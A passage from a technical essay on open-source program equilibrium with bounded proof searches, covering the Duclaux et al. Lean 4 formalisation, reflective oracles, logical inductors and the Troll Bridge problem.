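With no limit on proof length, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot finds no proof that DupocBot defects, because that would require PA to prove that DupocBot's search fails, and hence that PA is consistent. This reason no longer applies once proof length is limited. When a limited search fails, S can prove that it does by checking every candidate proof. If some proof of the failure is short enough for CupodBot to find, both programs defect.

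Critch and colleagues conjectured that the outcome for large k is the same as in the table, but left this as an open problem. They pointed out that the programs aren't exact mirror images, because the proof checker inside them doesn't treat cooperation and defection symmetrically. Symmetry therefore can't be used to show that both searches succeed or both fail. If cooperating is coded as 0 and defecting as 1, a statement about cooperation might have a slightly shorter proof than the corresponding statement about defection, and a difference of one symbol can determine whether a proof fits within the limit k.

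Duclaux and colleagues designed S to remove this asymmetry. Their argument is:

1. Take any proof in S and exchange the two action constants throughout. Each logical step is still valid. The axioms of PA don't mention the constants, and S includes the action axiom in both orders. The result is therefore a valid proof with the same number of symbols.
2. DupocBot(k) looks for a proof of "CupodBot(k) cooperates with DupocBot(k)". The exchange turns this sentence into "DupocBot(k) defects against CupodBot(k)", which is the one that CupodBot(k) looks for.
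3. By line 1, either both sentences have proofs of at most k symbols or neither does. So both searches succeed or both fail.
4. If both succeed, DupocBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. But DupocBot would then have proved that CupodBot cooperates, which is false, and S is sound.
5. So both searches fail. DupocBot defects and gets 3, while CupodBot cooperates and gets 0.

This holds for every k. Line 2 takes some care, because a sentence of arithmetic refers to a program by a code number, and exchanging the two action constants doesn't change an ordinary number. Duclaux and colleagues therefore build each program's name from these constants, so that exchanging them turns the name of DupocBot(k) into the name of CupodBot(k).

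The argument relies on coding the two actions symmetrically, so it solves the open problem for S but not for a system in which cooperating is 0 and defecting is 1. I would be surprised if the outcome were different there, since the choice of code seems irrelevant to the game. But the result would need another proof, which would have to deal with the lengths that the symmetry lets Duclaux and colleagues ignore.

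### A program that always defects

Critch and colleagues also define DIMCID, for "defect if my cooperation implies defection from the opponent". DIMCID(k) defects if it finds a proof of at most k characters that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. It is meant to defect only against opponents that would take advantage of it. Critch and colleagues said, as an easy example, that DIMCID and CooperateBot cooperate with each other.

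Duclaux and colleagues prove that this is wrong, and that DIMCID defects against every opponent once k is large enough:

1. Suppose there is a short proof that DIMCID(k) defects.
2. A few more symbols give a proof of "if DIMCID(k) cooperates, its opponent defects", because the premise is false.
3. DIMCID(k) finds this proof and defects.
4. So S proves, for all large k, that if there is a short proof that DIMCID(k) defects, then it defects. We can take "short" to mean at most k/2 characters, which leaves room for the extra symbols in line 2.
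5. By Critch's theorem, DIMCID(k) defects for all large k.

This doesn't depend on the opponent's behaviour. The proof that DIMCID finds is spurious in the same way as the one that makes an agent take the 5. DIMCID benefits from the mistake against CooperateBot, where it gets 3, but it doesn't behave as its designers intended. The result also settles another of the open problems, the match between DupocBot(k) and DIMCID(k). DIMCID defects when k is large, so DupocBot can't prove that DIMCID cooperates, and both defect.

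A similar program, CIMCIC, cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". This is safe because CIMCIC makes the premise true when it acts on its proof, so by soundness the opponent does cooperate. DIMCID makes the premise of its proof false, so the proof implies nothing about what the opponent does. For large k, CIMCIC(k) cooperates with its copy and with DupocBot(k).

### Proving that a search has failed

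Löb's theorem helps with statements that become true when a program finds a proof of them. A limit on proof length creates a different difficulty for statements that are true only because a search fails. We might expect that whenever a program finds no proof within k symbols, another program could prove this within k symbols. Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that this can't always be so:

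```
def AntiBot():
    if S proves "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" in at most k symbols:
        cooperate
    else:
        defect
```

1. Suppose S has such a proof. AntiBot then finds it and cooperates, so S has proved a falsehood. This is impossible if S is sound.
2. So there is no such proof. AntiBot's search fails, and it defects.
3. The sentence "AntiBot defects against AntiBot" is therefore true, but by line 2 it has no proof of at most k symbols.
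4. If S could always prove within k symbols that a search of length k fails and what the program does as a result, it would have a proof of that sentence, contradicting line 3.

S can still prove that AntiBot defects, but only with a proof longer than k symbols. AntiBot's sentence resembles Gödel's "this sentence has no proof", except that it concerns proofs of at most k symbols.

The difficulty also affects games. CupodTrollBot(k) searches for a proof, of at most k symbols, that its opponent is literally CupodBot(k). It defects if it finds one and cooperates otherwise. Against DupocBot(k), no such proof exists because S is sound, so CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates for every k.

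DupocBot cooperates in return only if it can prove, in at most k symbols, that CupodTrollBot cooperates. The proof has to show that CupodTrollBot's own search, through proofs of up to k symbols, fails. Nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists. If one does, both programs cooperate and get 2. Otherwise, DupocBot defects and gets 3, and CupodTrollBot gets 0.

### How long is a proof of consistency?

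The match depends on Con(n), the sentence that no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction. Unlike full consistency, Con(n) involves only finitely many proofs, so S can prove it for each n. The open question is how long the proof has to be.

Suppose S had a contradiction with a proof slightly shorter than k. Since anything follows from a contradiction, a few more symbols would give a proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, and CupodTrollBot's search would succeed. So if DupocBot can prove that the search fails, it can also prove, with a little extra work, that S has no contradiction of length slightly below k. Duclaux and colleagues state this more precisely. If DupocBot finds its proof, then S proves Con(n) for some n close to k, in not much more than k symbols.

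The connection also works in the other direction. S has a short proof that DupocBot isn't CupodBot. If S also had a k-symbol proof that DupocBot is CupodBot, combining the two would give a contradiction only slightly longer than k symbols. If S can prove in somewhat fewer than k symbols that no contradiction of that length exists, DupocBot can show that CupodTrollBot's search fails, and the two cooperate.

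Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák proved that the shortest proof of Con(n) has at least about n^ε symbols, for some constant ε > 0. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that this lower bound implies Gödel's second theorem. If a system had a single proof that Con(n) holds for every n, then substituting a particular n would add only about log n symbols, which is eventually less than n^ε. Pudlák also showed that PA can prove its own Con(n) with a proof whose length is at most polynomial in n, as *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) reports.

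These bounds don't determine the outcome of the match. Suppose, for illustration, that the budget n is 1,000,000 symbols and the lower and upper bounds are √n and n². The shortest proof could then have anywhere from 1,000 to 10¹² symbols. Pudlák's *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) gives tighter bounds for proofs that can use Rosser's C-rule, which lets a proof name an object once it has shown that such an object exists. With this rule, the lower bound rises to a constant times n/(log n)², and some systems with finitely many axioms have an upper bound of a constant times n. Even these bounds would leave the outcome open, because a proof of length n/2 would fit the budget and one of length 2n would not.

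Duclaux and colleagues study twelve programs, which form 78 possible pairs, counting each program against its copy. They determine the outcome for 69 pairs and show that the other nine depend on questions of this kind. For those nine, they usually report the outcome that would follow if the proofs were too long, but they label this a convention and repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption. One of the nine, CupodBot against CIMCIC, was another of the open problems. It has three possible outcomes, depending on which of the two programs, if either, finds the proof it needs.

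### Can the programs avoid the problem?

CupodTrollBot oddly searches for a proof that two texts are the same when it could simply compare them. If it compared them directly, DupocBot could verify the comparison in a short proof, and the two would cooperate for large k. We therefore learn more from this example about how CupodTrollBot performs its test than about cooperation.

There is more reason to worry about PrudentBot. Critch and colleagues asked whether it has a version with limited proofs, and Duclaux and colleagues supply one. Their version applies PrudentBot's two tests but limits each proof to k symbols and drops the second test's premise that the system is consistent. When two copies meet, each has to prove that the other defects against DefectBot, which it does because its proof search fails. Both copies cooperate if the proof of that failure is short enough, and otherwise both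 defect. The same is true when PrudentBot meets DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues say that unlimited PrudentBot can move to a stronger system for this test, whereas a limited version can only use a larger budget. I think this is too pessimistic. The second test could restore the premise by looking for a proof in S of "if S is consistent, my opponent defects against DefectBot". If S is consistent, no search can find a proof that DefectBot cooperates. S can prove this for all budgets at once, and applying it to a particular k only requires writing down k. The proof for the second test is therefore short, and Critch's theorem should then give cooperation between two copies when k is large.

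A larger budget should also help. PA can prove Con(n) in a number of symbols polynomial in n, so a DupocBot whose budget is a high enough power of k should be able to prove that a search of length k fails. In all nine undecided matches, the two programs have the same k. This is a natural choice for a tournament, but there is no reason to expect separately written programs to share a k.

Neither solution works against every opponent. If the opponent searches for proofs in a stronger system, DupocBot may have to prove that the stronger system has no short proof of a contradiction. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectures that a system T has no polynomial-length proofs of such statements about T plus the axiom that T is consistent. If he is right, no fixed power of the opponent's budget would always be enough for DupocBot. PrudentBot had a similar difficulty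 with the FairBot that searches in PA+1, but the proof it needed didn't exist, while DupocBot's exists and may be too long to find.

### Nobody has calculated how large k must be

The results hold either for every k or for every k above some threshold. DupocBot's defection against DefectBot and CupodBot holds for every k, because the argument uses only soundness and the exchange of constants. Its cooperation with itself holds above a threshold that nobody has calculated. Duclaux and colleagues give no explicit threshold even for DupocBot's cooperation with CooperateBot, because they rely on Gödel's completeness theorem. The theorem guarantees a proof of any sentence that holds in every structure satisfying the axioms, but gives no information about the proof's length.

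Levine presents the missing calculation as an open problem. If □P → P has a proof of k symbols in some system, then by Löb's theorem P has a proof too. Levine asks how many symbols the shortest proof of P may need, as a function of k and the length of P. A polynomial bound with explicit constants for one standard system would let researchers calculate a sufficient budget. They could first use it to find a specific threshold above which two copies of DupocBot(k) cooperate. As a smaller first step, Levine suggests running limited proof searches for two particular programs in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which they cooperate. One could then check whether this k grows polynomially with the length of the programs.

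Levine says that to get the threshold, one should first establish the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires and then use "the repaired cooperation argument". "Internal domination" seems to refer to a condition missing from Critch's 2016 statement. The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough, but line 3 of the proof also requires S to prove that it does. For an example where the difference matters, let p(k) be "no number up to k codes a proof of a contradiction in S", and let f(k) be k if p(k) is true and 0 otherwise.

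1. If S is consistent, f(k) = k for every k, so f grows fast enough.
2. When f(k) = 0, the statement □_f(k) p(k) is false, because no proof has length 0. The implication □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) is then true.
3. When f(k) isn't 0, p(k) is true by the definition of f, so the implication is true again.
4. S can carry out lines 2 and 3, so it proves the implication for every k.
5. Critch's theorem, as stated, would now let S prove p(k) for every k above some k̂. S would then prove its own consistency, which is impossible if it is consistent.

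The theorem therefore also requires S to be able to prove that f outgrows the other lengths. Two DupocBots still cooperate, because in their case f(k) is k, and S can prove that k eventually exceeds any fixed power of log k.

Levine states the problem without explaining what was repaired in the cooperation argument. The repaired argument is most likely Critch's derivation with this condition added and checked for the system in question. Critch's proof for programs that aren't copies also has a smaller gap, because it treats f as increasing although the theorem doesn't require f to be. An explicit threshold would need both the condition and actual values for the constants, including those in E.

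Even if we knew the threshold, we wouldn't know how long the programs take to run. In the code that Critch and colleagues give, the program tries every string of characters in alphabetical order. With an alphabet of 100 characters, there are 10²⁰⁰⁰ strings of length 1,000. But the cooperation theorem doesn't depend on the search order, and if both programs tried the right proof first, they would cooperate in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DupocBots with a good search method could finish and cooperate on an ordinary computer, but leave open how different the two programs could be before this stopped working.

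## Having the proofs checked by machine

Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem appeared in 2016 without a condition it needs, and Critch and colleagues later published the false claim that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot. Many of these arguments take only about ten lines, but such mistakes are easy to make because an invalid step from one line to the next can look valid. One line may be about what a program does, the next about what S proves about the program, and the next about what S proves about its own proofs.

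Duclaux and colleagues list three statements about a sentence φ that are easy to confuse:

- S has no proof of φ with at most k symbols.
- S has a proof of ¬φ with at most k symbols.
- S proves that φ has no proof with at most k symbols.

If S is sound, the search for a proof of φ fails whenever S proves ¬φ or proves that φ has no short proof. But a failed search doesn't mean that S can prove ¬φ, because φ may be true and have only long proofs.

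A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. Duclaux and colleagues use Lean 4. Its core, called the kernel, accepts a theorem only if every step of its proof follows from the rules of Lean's logic. In Lean, a sentence of S is a piece of data, like a number or a list, while "S proves this sentence" is a statement that needs its own proof. The kernel rejects an argument that treats one as the other. Lean's logic is also strong enough to prove that S is sound, which S can't prove about itself.

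### Turning a match into a theorem

Duclaux and colleagues first define programs as data. A program can return a fixed action, simulate another program, or search for a proof of a hypothesis and choose its next step based on the result. DupocBot(k), for example, consists of the budget k, the hypothesis "my opponent cooperates with me", the action C if the search succeeds, and the action D if it fails. Hypotheses are a second type of data. A hypothesis can be that one program plays a certain action against another, that two programs are identical, or that another hypothesis has a proof of at most k symbols.

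Each program also needs a number code. The main tool is the formula (x + y)² + y, which packs two numbers x and y into one. For example, the pair (2, 3) becomes 25 + 3 = 28. To unpack 28, we take the largest square no greater than it, which is 25 = 5², so x + y = 5. The remainder is y = 3, which leaves x = 2. Repeated packing gives a code for a whole program. A sentence can then refer to DupocBot(k) with a short expression that contains k in binary.

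The next definition is the exact length of a proof. A proof in S is a tree of steps, each containing all the formulas in use at that point, written out in full. Its length is the total number of symbols in the steps, plus one for each step, plus the length of every expression used as the example in proving a "there is" statement. A proof with three steps of 3, 5 and 9 symbols and one example of 4 symbols has length 4 + 6 + 10 + 4 = 24.

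Counting the examples separately keeps the search finite. "There is a number x such that 0 = 0" follows from 0 = 0 with any number as the example, and the example doesn't appear in either sentence. If examples didn't add to a proof's length, this sentence would have infinitely many proofs of the same length.

An evaluator then defines what each program plays. Some matches need only simulation. DBot does the opposite of what its opponent does against DefectBot, and TitForTatBot copies what its opponent does against CooperateBot. When the two meet:

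1. DBot simulates TitForTatBot against DefectBot.
2. In that simulation, TitForTatBot checks how DefectBot treats CooperateBot. DefectBot defects, so TitForTatBot defects too.
3. DBot does the opposite and cooperates.
4. TitForTatBot simulates DBot against CooperateBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so DBot defects.
5. TitForTatBot copies this and defects.

DBot therefore gets 0 and TitForTatBot gets 3. Other simulations never end, such as one between two MirrorBots, because MirrorBot does whatever its opponent does against MirrorBot. So the evaluator takes an extra number, called fuel, which limits how far it can go. A program plays an action if some amount of fuel is enough to produce it, and more fuel never changes that action.

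The evaluator treats a proof search differently, defining its result by whether S has a proof of at most k symbols. It never tries candidate proofs, because even a modest budget allows far too many. Somebody has to settle whether such a proof exists by proving a theorem in Lean, so the outcomes of matches between proof-searching programs come from reasoning about the programs rather than from running them.

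Each result follows the same template, which gives the two programs, their actions, and whether the result holds for every k or only for every sufficiently large k. For example, the theorem for DupocBot against CupodBot gives D and C for every k. Whenever Lean builds the project, automatic checks confirm that every pair either has a theorem in this form or is explicitly stated to be open. The development uses only Lean's three standard axioms and never uses "sorry", the command that lets a user leave a gap in a proof.

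Six of the twelve programs never search for proofs, so 21 of the 69 decided pairs involve only ordinary computations like the one above. Of the 57 pairs that involve a proof search, the theorems decide 48.

The other nine have either-or theorems. For example, DBot cooperates with DupocBot because DupocBot defects against DefectBot. To cooperate in return, DupocBot needs a short proof that its own search against DefectBot fails. The kernel has checked that both programs cooperate if such a proof fits the budget, and that DupocBot otherwise defects while DBot cooperates. Which case holds depends on the length of consistency proofs, which is an open question.

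### Where the 159,000 lines went

The development has about 159,000 lines of Lean and about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. It took about two months, with changes to the code on 23 days.

| Part of the work | Days with changes | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| S, the evaluator, and Löb's theorem for limited proofs, with one assumption left unproved | 4 | 23,000 |
| Proof of that assumption | 5 | 96,000 |
| Outcomes of the 78 pairs | 8 | 20,000 |
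| Programs with only partial information about their opponents | 2 | 14,000 |
| Reading guide and audit | 5 | 6,000 |

About 60% of the lines prove one fact, that S can verify its own proofs using limited resources. Critch had assumed this and supported it with a short informal argument. The difference in length between that argument and 96,000 lines shows how much detail people skip when they say that a system can check its own proofs, but it doesn't show that the assumption was doubtful.

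The version of this fact without lengths is P3, whose proof is also long. Löb's theorem follows easily once P1 to P3 are available. Bailitis (2024) met the same obstacle in *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Coq*, a bachelor's thesis at Saarland University, which defines a provability predicate for PA in the proof assistant Coq and checks much of what it needs to satisfy, but leaves P3 for later work. To get a complete proof of Löb's theorem, Bailitis used a predicate from Lawrence Paulson's earlier machine-checked proof of Gödel's incompleteness theorems. *Löb's Theorem*, also by Bailitis (2024), gives a version for the proof assistant Isabelle. It concerns provability in a theory of finite sets instead of PA, and the facts it needs follow readily from Paulson's results.

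Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, but agents built on Anthropic's Claude language models wrote most of the Lean code. They argue that it doesn't matter who wrote a proof if the kernel has checked it. *Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, gives a measure of what such agents can do. It reports that people proved 45 outcomes by hand in an earlier Lean development with nine programs, and that an automated pipeline then proved 40 of them again without help. Since all 45 already had proofs, we can't infer from this how the pipeline would do on an open problem.

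### What a reader still has to check

Lean's kernel checks that a theorem follows from the definitions, but it can't check that the definitions mean what their names suggest. If someone had written the evaluator so that every proof search fails, Lean would accept a proof that two DupocBots defect against each other, but the theorem would be about programs other than the real DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore single out ten definitions that a reader has to trust. Three of them fix S, the length of a proof and the formula □ₖ. Six determine how programs and their hypotheses become numbers and sentences of arithmetic, and the last is the evaluator. A reader must also trust the definitions in Foundation, the Lean library of mathematical logic that the project builds on, and should check that each program's code matches its description. All of this is still far less work than reading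 159,000 lines.

Some errors in a definition would be hard to spot. Bailitis, Kirst and Forster (2025), in *Löb’s Theorem and Provability Predicates in Rocq*, point out that a single formal system has many provability predicates of different strengths. A classic example comes from the logician J. Barkley Rosser. Call φ Rosser-provable if φ has a proof in PA and no proof with a smaller code number proves ¬φ. If PA is consistent, the Rosser-provable sentences are exactly the provable ones. Yet Löb's theorem fails for this predicate:

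1. PA proves ¬⊥. Let m be the code number of such a proof.
2. PA can check each number below m and confirm that none of them codes a proof of ⊥.
3. So PA proves that any proof of ⊥ would have a larger code number than this proof of ¬⊥, and hence that ⊥ isn't Rosser-provable.
4. PA therefore proves "if ⊥ is Rosser-provable, then ⊥", because the premise is false.
5. If Löb's theorem held for Rosser-provability, PA would prove ⊥. A consistent PA doesn't.

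Duclaux and colleagues prove in Lean that □ₖφ is true exactly when φ has a proof of at most k symbols. A bounded version of Rosser's predicate would pass that test too, so it isn't enough to know that a formula is true of the right sentences. Their proof of Löb's theorem is a better test, because it would fail for Rosser's predicate. I think this is a good reason to prove many consequences of a definition, including some that nobody doubts.

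The choice of S also remains a human judgement. The theorem about DupocBot and CupodBot concerns a system with two interchangeable action constants, and the kernel can't check whether another system would have been more natural. Checking a theorem for "every sufficiently large k" in Lean adds no information about the threshold. Duclaux and colleagues also simulate how populations of these programs change over time, using the outcomes from Lean as input, but Lean doesn't check the simulations.

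Translation from ordinary language raises a similar problem. The pipeline in *Proving Your Way to Cooperation* goes from a verbal description of a strategy to a theorem in Lean. The kernel can check the theorem, but a person still has to check that the Lean program matches the description. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* makes an assumption of this kind explicit. Its players attest that they intend to cooperate, and its results depend on the attestation being truthful. The development states this assumption in one place, with an example that satisfies it and another that violates it, so a reader can see exactly what Lean has left unproved.

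### Programs with no limit on proofs

A. M. Berns's *Formalized Agent Foundations* (2026) is another Lean library. It covers the modal agents that Barasz and colleagues defined, which have no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues consider it the closest earlier work to theirs, but note that it has no proof lengths or evaluator.

Matches between modal agents are much easier to check by machine, because each one reduces to a question in the provability logic GL. For two FairBots, the question is whether GL proves

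(a ↔ □b) ∧ □(a ↔ □b) ∧ (b ↔ □a) ∧ □(b ↔ □a) → a.

This means that if the two programs' equations hold and are provable, the first FairBot cooperates. GL proves it. For FairBot against DefectBot, we would replace the second equation with b ↔ ⊥, add the premise ¬□⊥, and check whether ¬a follows. The premise is necessary because PA can't prove that FairBot defects.

*Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) gives a procedure for deciding such questions inside the proof assistant HOL Light. The paper applies it to formulas about consistency and provability, and reports that general-purpose proof search seems unable to handle most of them. The stage calculation gives the same answers by hand. Neither method can decide a match with a proof budget, because GL cannot express the length of a proof.

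### A proof assistant that trusts a copy of itself

A program that builds a successor has to infer φ from "the successor's system proves φ". Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL with an application to model polymorphism*, carried out this step in HOL4, one of several proof assistants that use higher-order logic (HOL). They work with two copies of this logic. The outer copy is the logic of HOL4, and the inner copy is a formal description of that logic inside HOL4.

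Gödel's second theorem prevents HOL from proving its own consistency, so the outer copy needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume a type large enough to serve as a universe of sets, which is comparable to assuming what set theorists call a strongly inaccessible cardinal. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The assumption provides a model of inner HOL, in which every inner expression has a value.
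2. An earlier machine-checked theorem shows that whatever inner HOL proves is true in every model.
3. For a given φ, a program produces a proof that φ means the same in this model as it does outside. It works up from the parts of φ. For "the number after x", for instance, it proves that the value of the inner expression is the model's copy of x + 1.
4. So if inner HOL proves φ, then φ holds in outer HOL.

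Line 3 covers everything that outer HOL can express except statements about the whole universe of sets, which can't contain a copy of itself.

This doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle. Outer HOL trusts inner HOL only because it has an assumption that inner HOL lacks, just as T₁ could trust T₀ in the chain of weaker systems. Inner HOL can't use the assumption again to trust a third copy. For systems that replace themselves repeatedly, Fallenstein and Kumar therefore assume an infinite hierarchy of large cardinals. They use it to implement model polymorphism, a technique that allows the same kind of reasoning to be used more than once.

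## Replacing proof by probability

If the proof DupocBot(k) needs is even one symbol longer than k, it defects against an opponent that almost certainly cooperates, just as it would against DefectBot. Levine points out that an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need degrees of belief about what that program will do before any proof is available. Degrees of belief might also avoid some of the earlier problems, since an agent that is only 99% sure of its own action hasn't ruled out the others.

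### An oracle that sometimes answers at random

Suppose a machine queries an oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above one half, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the machine always outputs 0, and if the oracle always answers no, the machine always outputs 1, so either answer is wrong.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, avoid the contradiction by letting the oracle answer some questions at random. Their machines are programs that can toss coins and call an oracle O, and O(M, p) asks whether M outputs 1 with probability above p. M may itself call O. An oracle is reflective if it follows two rules for every machine M that is certain to halt with output 0 or 1:

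- If M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, then O(M, p) is always 1.
- If M outputs 1 with probability less than p, then O(M, p) is always 0.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

The contrary machine M outputs 1 − O(M, ½). Let q be the probability that the oracle returns 1. Then M outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

1. Suppose 1 − q is greater than ½. The first rule then makes q equal to 1, so 1 − q is 0, which is a contradiction.
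2. Suppose 1 − q is less than ½. The second rule then makes q equal to 0, so 1 − q is 1, which is also a contradiction.
3. So 1 − q is ½, and the oracle answers 1 with probability ½. Neither rule forbids this.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that some oracle follows both rules for all such machines at once.

An agent with two actions, 0 and 1, can use this oracle to choose between them. Let u(a) be the payoff the world returns for action a, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent constructs a machine E that outputs 1 with probability (u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2, and takes action O(E, ½). In the five-and-ten problem, let action 1 be taking the 10, with a scaled payoff of 1, and action 0 be taking the 5, with a scaled payoff of 0.5. E then outputs 1 with probability 0.75, so the oracle answers 1 and the agent takes the 10.

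Spurious proofs cannot mislead this agent, because it never reasons from the assumption that it takes an action. But the agent needs u(a), which someone has to supply by marking where the agent's output enters the world and substituting a there. Fallenstein and colleagues assume that the agent already has such a model, as causal decision theory requires. The oracle therefore solves the problem of predicting programs that predict each other, but leaves open how an agent could work out for itself what another action would have led to.

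### What the oracle gives game theory, and what it costs

Several of these agents can share a world. Each agent's machine E refers to the other agents, whose machines refer back to it, but this causes no endless loop because each agent calls the oracle once instead of running the others. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agents' probabilities of acting form a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective for their machines.

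In matching pennies, suppose the player who wants the pennies to differ chose heads more than half the time. The oracle would then make the other player always choose heads, so the first player would always choose tails, contradicting the assumption. Only an oracle that answers both players at random with probability ½ is consistent. Modal agents had no equilibrium in this game. With a reflective oracle, the usual mixed equilibrium arises among programs that are ordinary parts of the world, whereas classical game theory specifies the players separately from the world.

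The oracle doesn't restore the cooperation between two FairBots. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, a difference of ⅓ when payoffs are scaled from 0 to 1. If action 1 is defecting, E outputs 1 with probability ⅔, so two copies of the agent both defect.

No program can compute a reflective oracle for all machines, but a program can compute one for a finite set of questions if the machines ask only questions from that set and make a limited number of calls. Fallenstein and colleagues turn n questions, with at most B calls per machine, into a game with n(2B + 1) players, whose equilibria give the answers. For example, three questions with at most two calls per machine need 15 players. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) reports that some full reflective oracles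 are limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that converge on the oracle's behaviour, but with no guarantee at any point of how close they are. Other full reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

The same paper doubts that anyone can justify assuming that all players use the same oracle, although the results depend on it. Suppose two drivers are safe if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle may lead both to keep left, and another may lead both to keep right. A shared oracle coordinates the drivers as a traffic rule would, but they could collide if each consulted a different one.

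*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles for agents that have to learn what kind of world they are in. These agents predict their own actions along with their observations, and each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it. What an agent learns about itself can therefore change its beliefs about similar agents. In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, the agent's own cooperation is evidence that the copy cooperates, so it compares a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. This is evidential decision theory, and the outcome is the opposite of the result for the causal agents of 2015.

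The agent's predictions can become accurate only if its starting beliefs give positive probability to the universe it is in. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. It is hard to meet when the universe contains other agents with equally rich beliefs, so Meulemans and colleagues use reflective oracles. They prove that their agents approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly the best one according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others. An agent that accurately predicts what happens can still have false beliefs about actions it never takes, so the difficulty from the five-and-ten problem can remain.

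### Prices for unproved sentences

A logical inductor is a program that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences without an oracle. Each day it sets a price between 0 and 1 for sentences of arithmetic, while a slow theorem prover outputs more and more theorems. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false, so its price works as a probability. In Levine's account, the defining condition is that no polynomial-time trader that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profit.

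Suppose the sentences in a list follow a recognisable pattern and are all provable, but the proof of the nth sentence appears long after day n. If the nth sentence kept selling for 0.70 on day n, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, collect 1, and repeat this forever. It would gain 0.30 each time and never have more than 0.70 at risk. The inductor's prices can't be exploited this way, so they must approach 1 before the proofs arrive.

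The condition also applies to sentences about the prices themselves, such as "on day n, the price of this sentence is below ½". If the price stayed clearly below ½ day after day, these sentences would be true and buyers would profit. If it stayed clearly above ½, they would be false and sellers would profit. The price therefore converges to ½, and no efficient trader can reliably tell which side of ½ it will fall on. The reflective oracle handled its contrary machine by randomising, and the inductor gets a similar result because its prices are too hard for these traders to predict.

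In the long run, a logical inductor has accurate beliefs about its current prices and trusts its later ones. Roughly, its current price for φ, conditional on its later price for φ being above 0.9, is at least about 0.9. Löb's theorem rules out the corresponding trust for PA. The inductor's trust is weaker, because a sentence with a high price can be false. The guarantee also concerns only the limit, so it doesn't show whether a reservoir controller's prices are good enough on the day of a particular flood.

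This doesn't determine how the agent chooses, so a designer has to add a decision rule. The obvious one is to take the action with the highest expected payoff given that the agent takes it. But bets about what follows from an action are settled only when the agent takes it. An agent could start out believing that taking the 10 yields −10, never take it, and so never correct the belief. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, by Abram Demski, prevents this with exploration, where the agent sometimes tries an action that doesn't look best.

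Designers would like the rate of exploration to fall over time, but a contributor to the discussion of *What Would I Do?* said this fails if the rate goes to 0 at any quickly computable speed. Demski also warns that an agent forced to explore would eventually press a button that destroys the world, if it had one.

Demski's policy selection uses prices from an early day to choose a policy for using the better prices of a later day. This helps in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, where the agent lost the million because it could work out what the predictor had done. On the early day, the agent can't yet foresee the predictor's decision, but the predictor can foresee the agent's policy, so the agent does best by choosing to take one box. The designer has to pick a day late enough for the agent to have sensible beliefs but early enough that it doesn't know too much. Demski calls the method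 a dirty trick and offers no principle for picking the day.

### Troll Bridge

Policy selection doesn't seem to solve a problem that Demski presents in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge or stay put. Staying has utility 0, and crossing normally has utility +10. But if the agent crosses while PA, the system it reasons in, is inconsistent, a troll destroys the bridge and the agent gets −10.

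Suppose the agent is modal UDT, tests crossing before staying for each payoff, and stays by default. Let χ be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10".

1. Suppose that PA proves χ and that the agent crosses.
2. PA proves that staying pays 0, so the agent never gets as far as looking for a payoff of −10. It crosses only if PA proves that crossing pays 10 or 0.
3. Either proof conflicts with χ, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
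4. PA then also proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10", because the premise is false. The agent looks for this sentence first and crosses if it finds a proof. PA can verify that, so it proves that the agent crosses.
5. By lines 3 and 4, PA is inconsistent. The troll destroys the bridge and the payoff is −10.
6. PA can carry out lines 1 to 5, so ⊢ □χ → χ. By Löb's theorem, ⊢ χ.

If PA is sound, it doesn't also prove that crossing yields 10 or 0. If it did, it would prove, using χ, that the agent doesn't cross, and yet the agent would cross. PA can't prove that staying yields 10 either, for a similar reason. So the agent stays and gets 0.

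Demski's own version applies Löb's theorem while still assuming that the agent crosses, and a reader pointed out that this isn't valid in general. Line 6 avoids the gap by dropping both assumptions first. The stage calculation gives the same answer:

| Stage | PA is inconsistent | Agent | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | crosses | −10 |
| 1 | false | stays | 0 |
| 2 | false | stays | 0 |

The agent crosses only at stage 0, where the troll destroys the bridge. χ is therefore true at every stage, and PA proves it. An agent that searches in PA+1 would cross this bridge and get 10, because PA+1 rules out stage 0. This agrees with the optimality theorem, since the consistency of PA is a fixed fact and the problem is extensional. But a troll that tests the consistency of PA+1 would stop that agent too.

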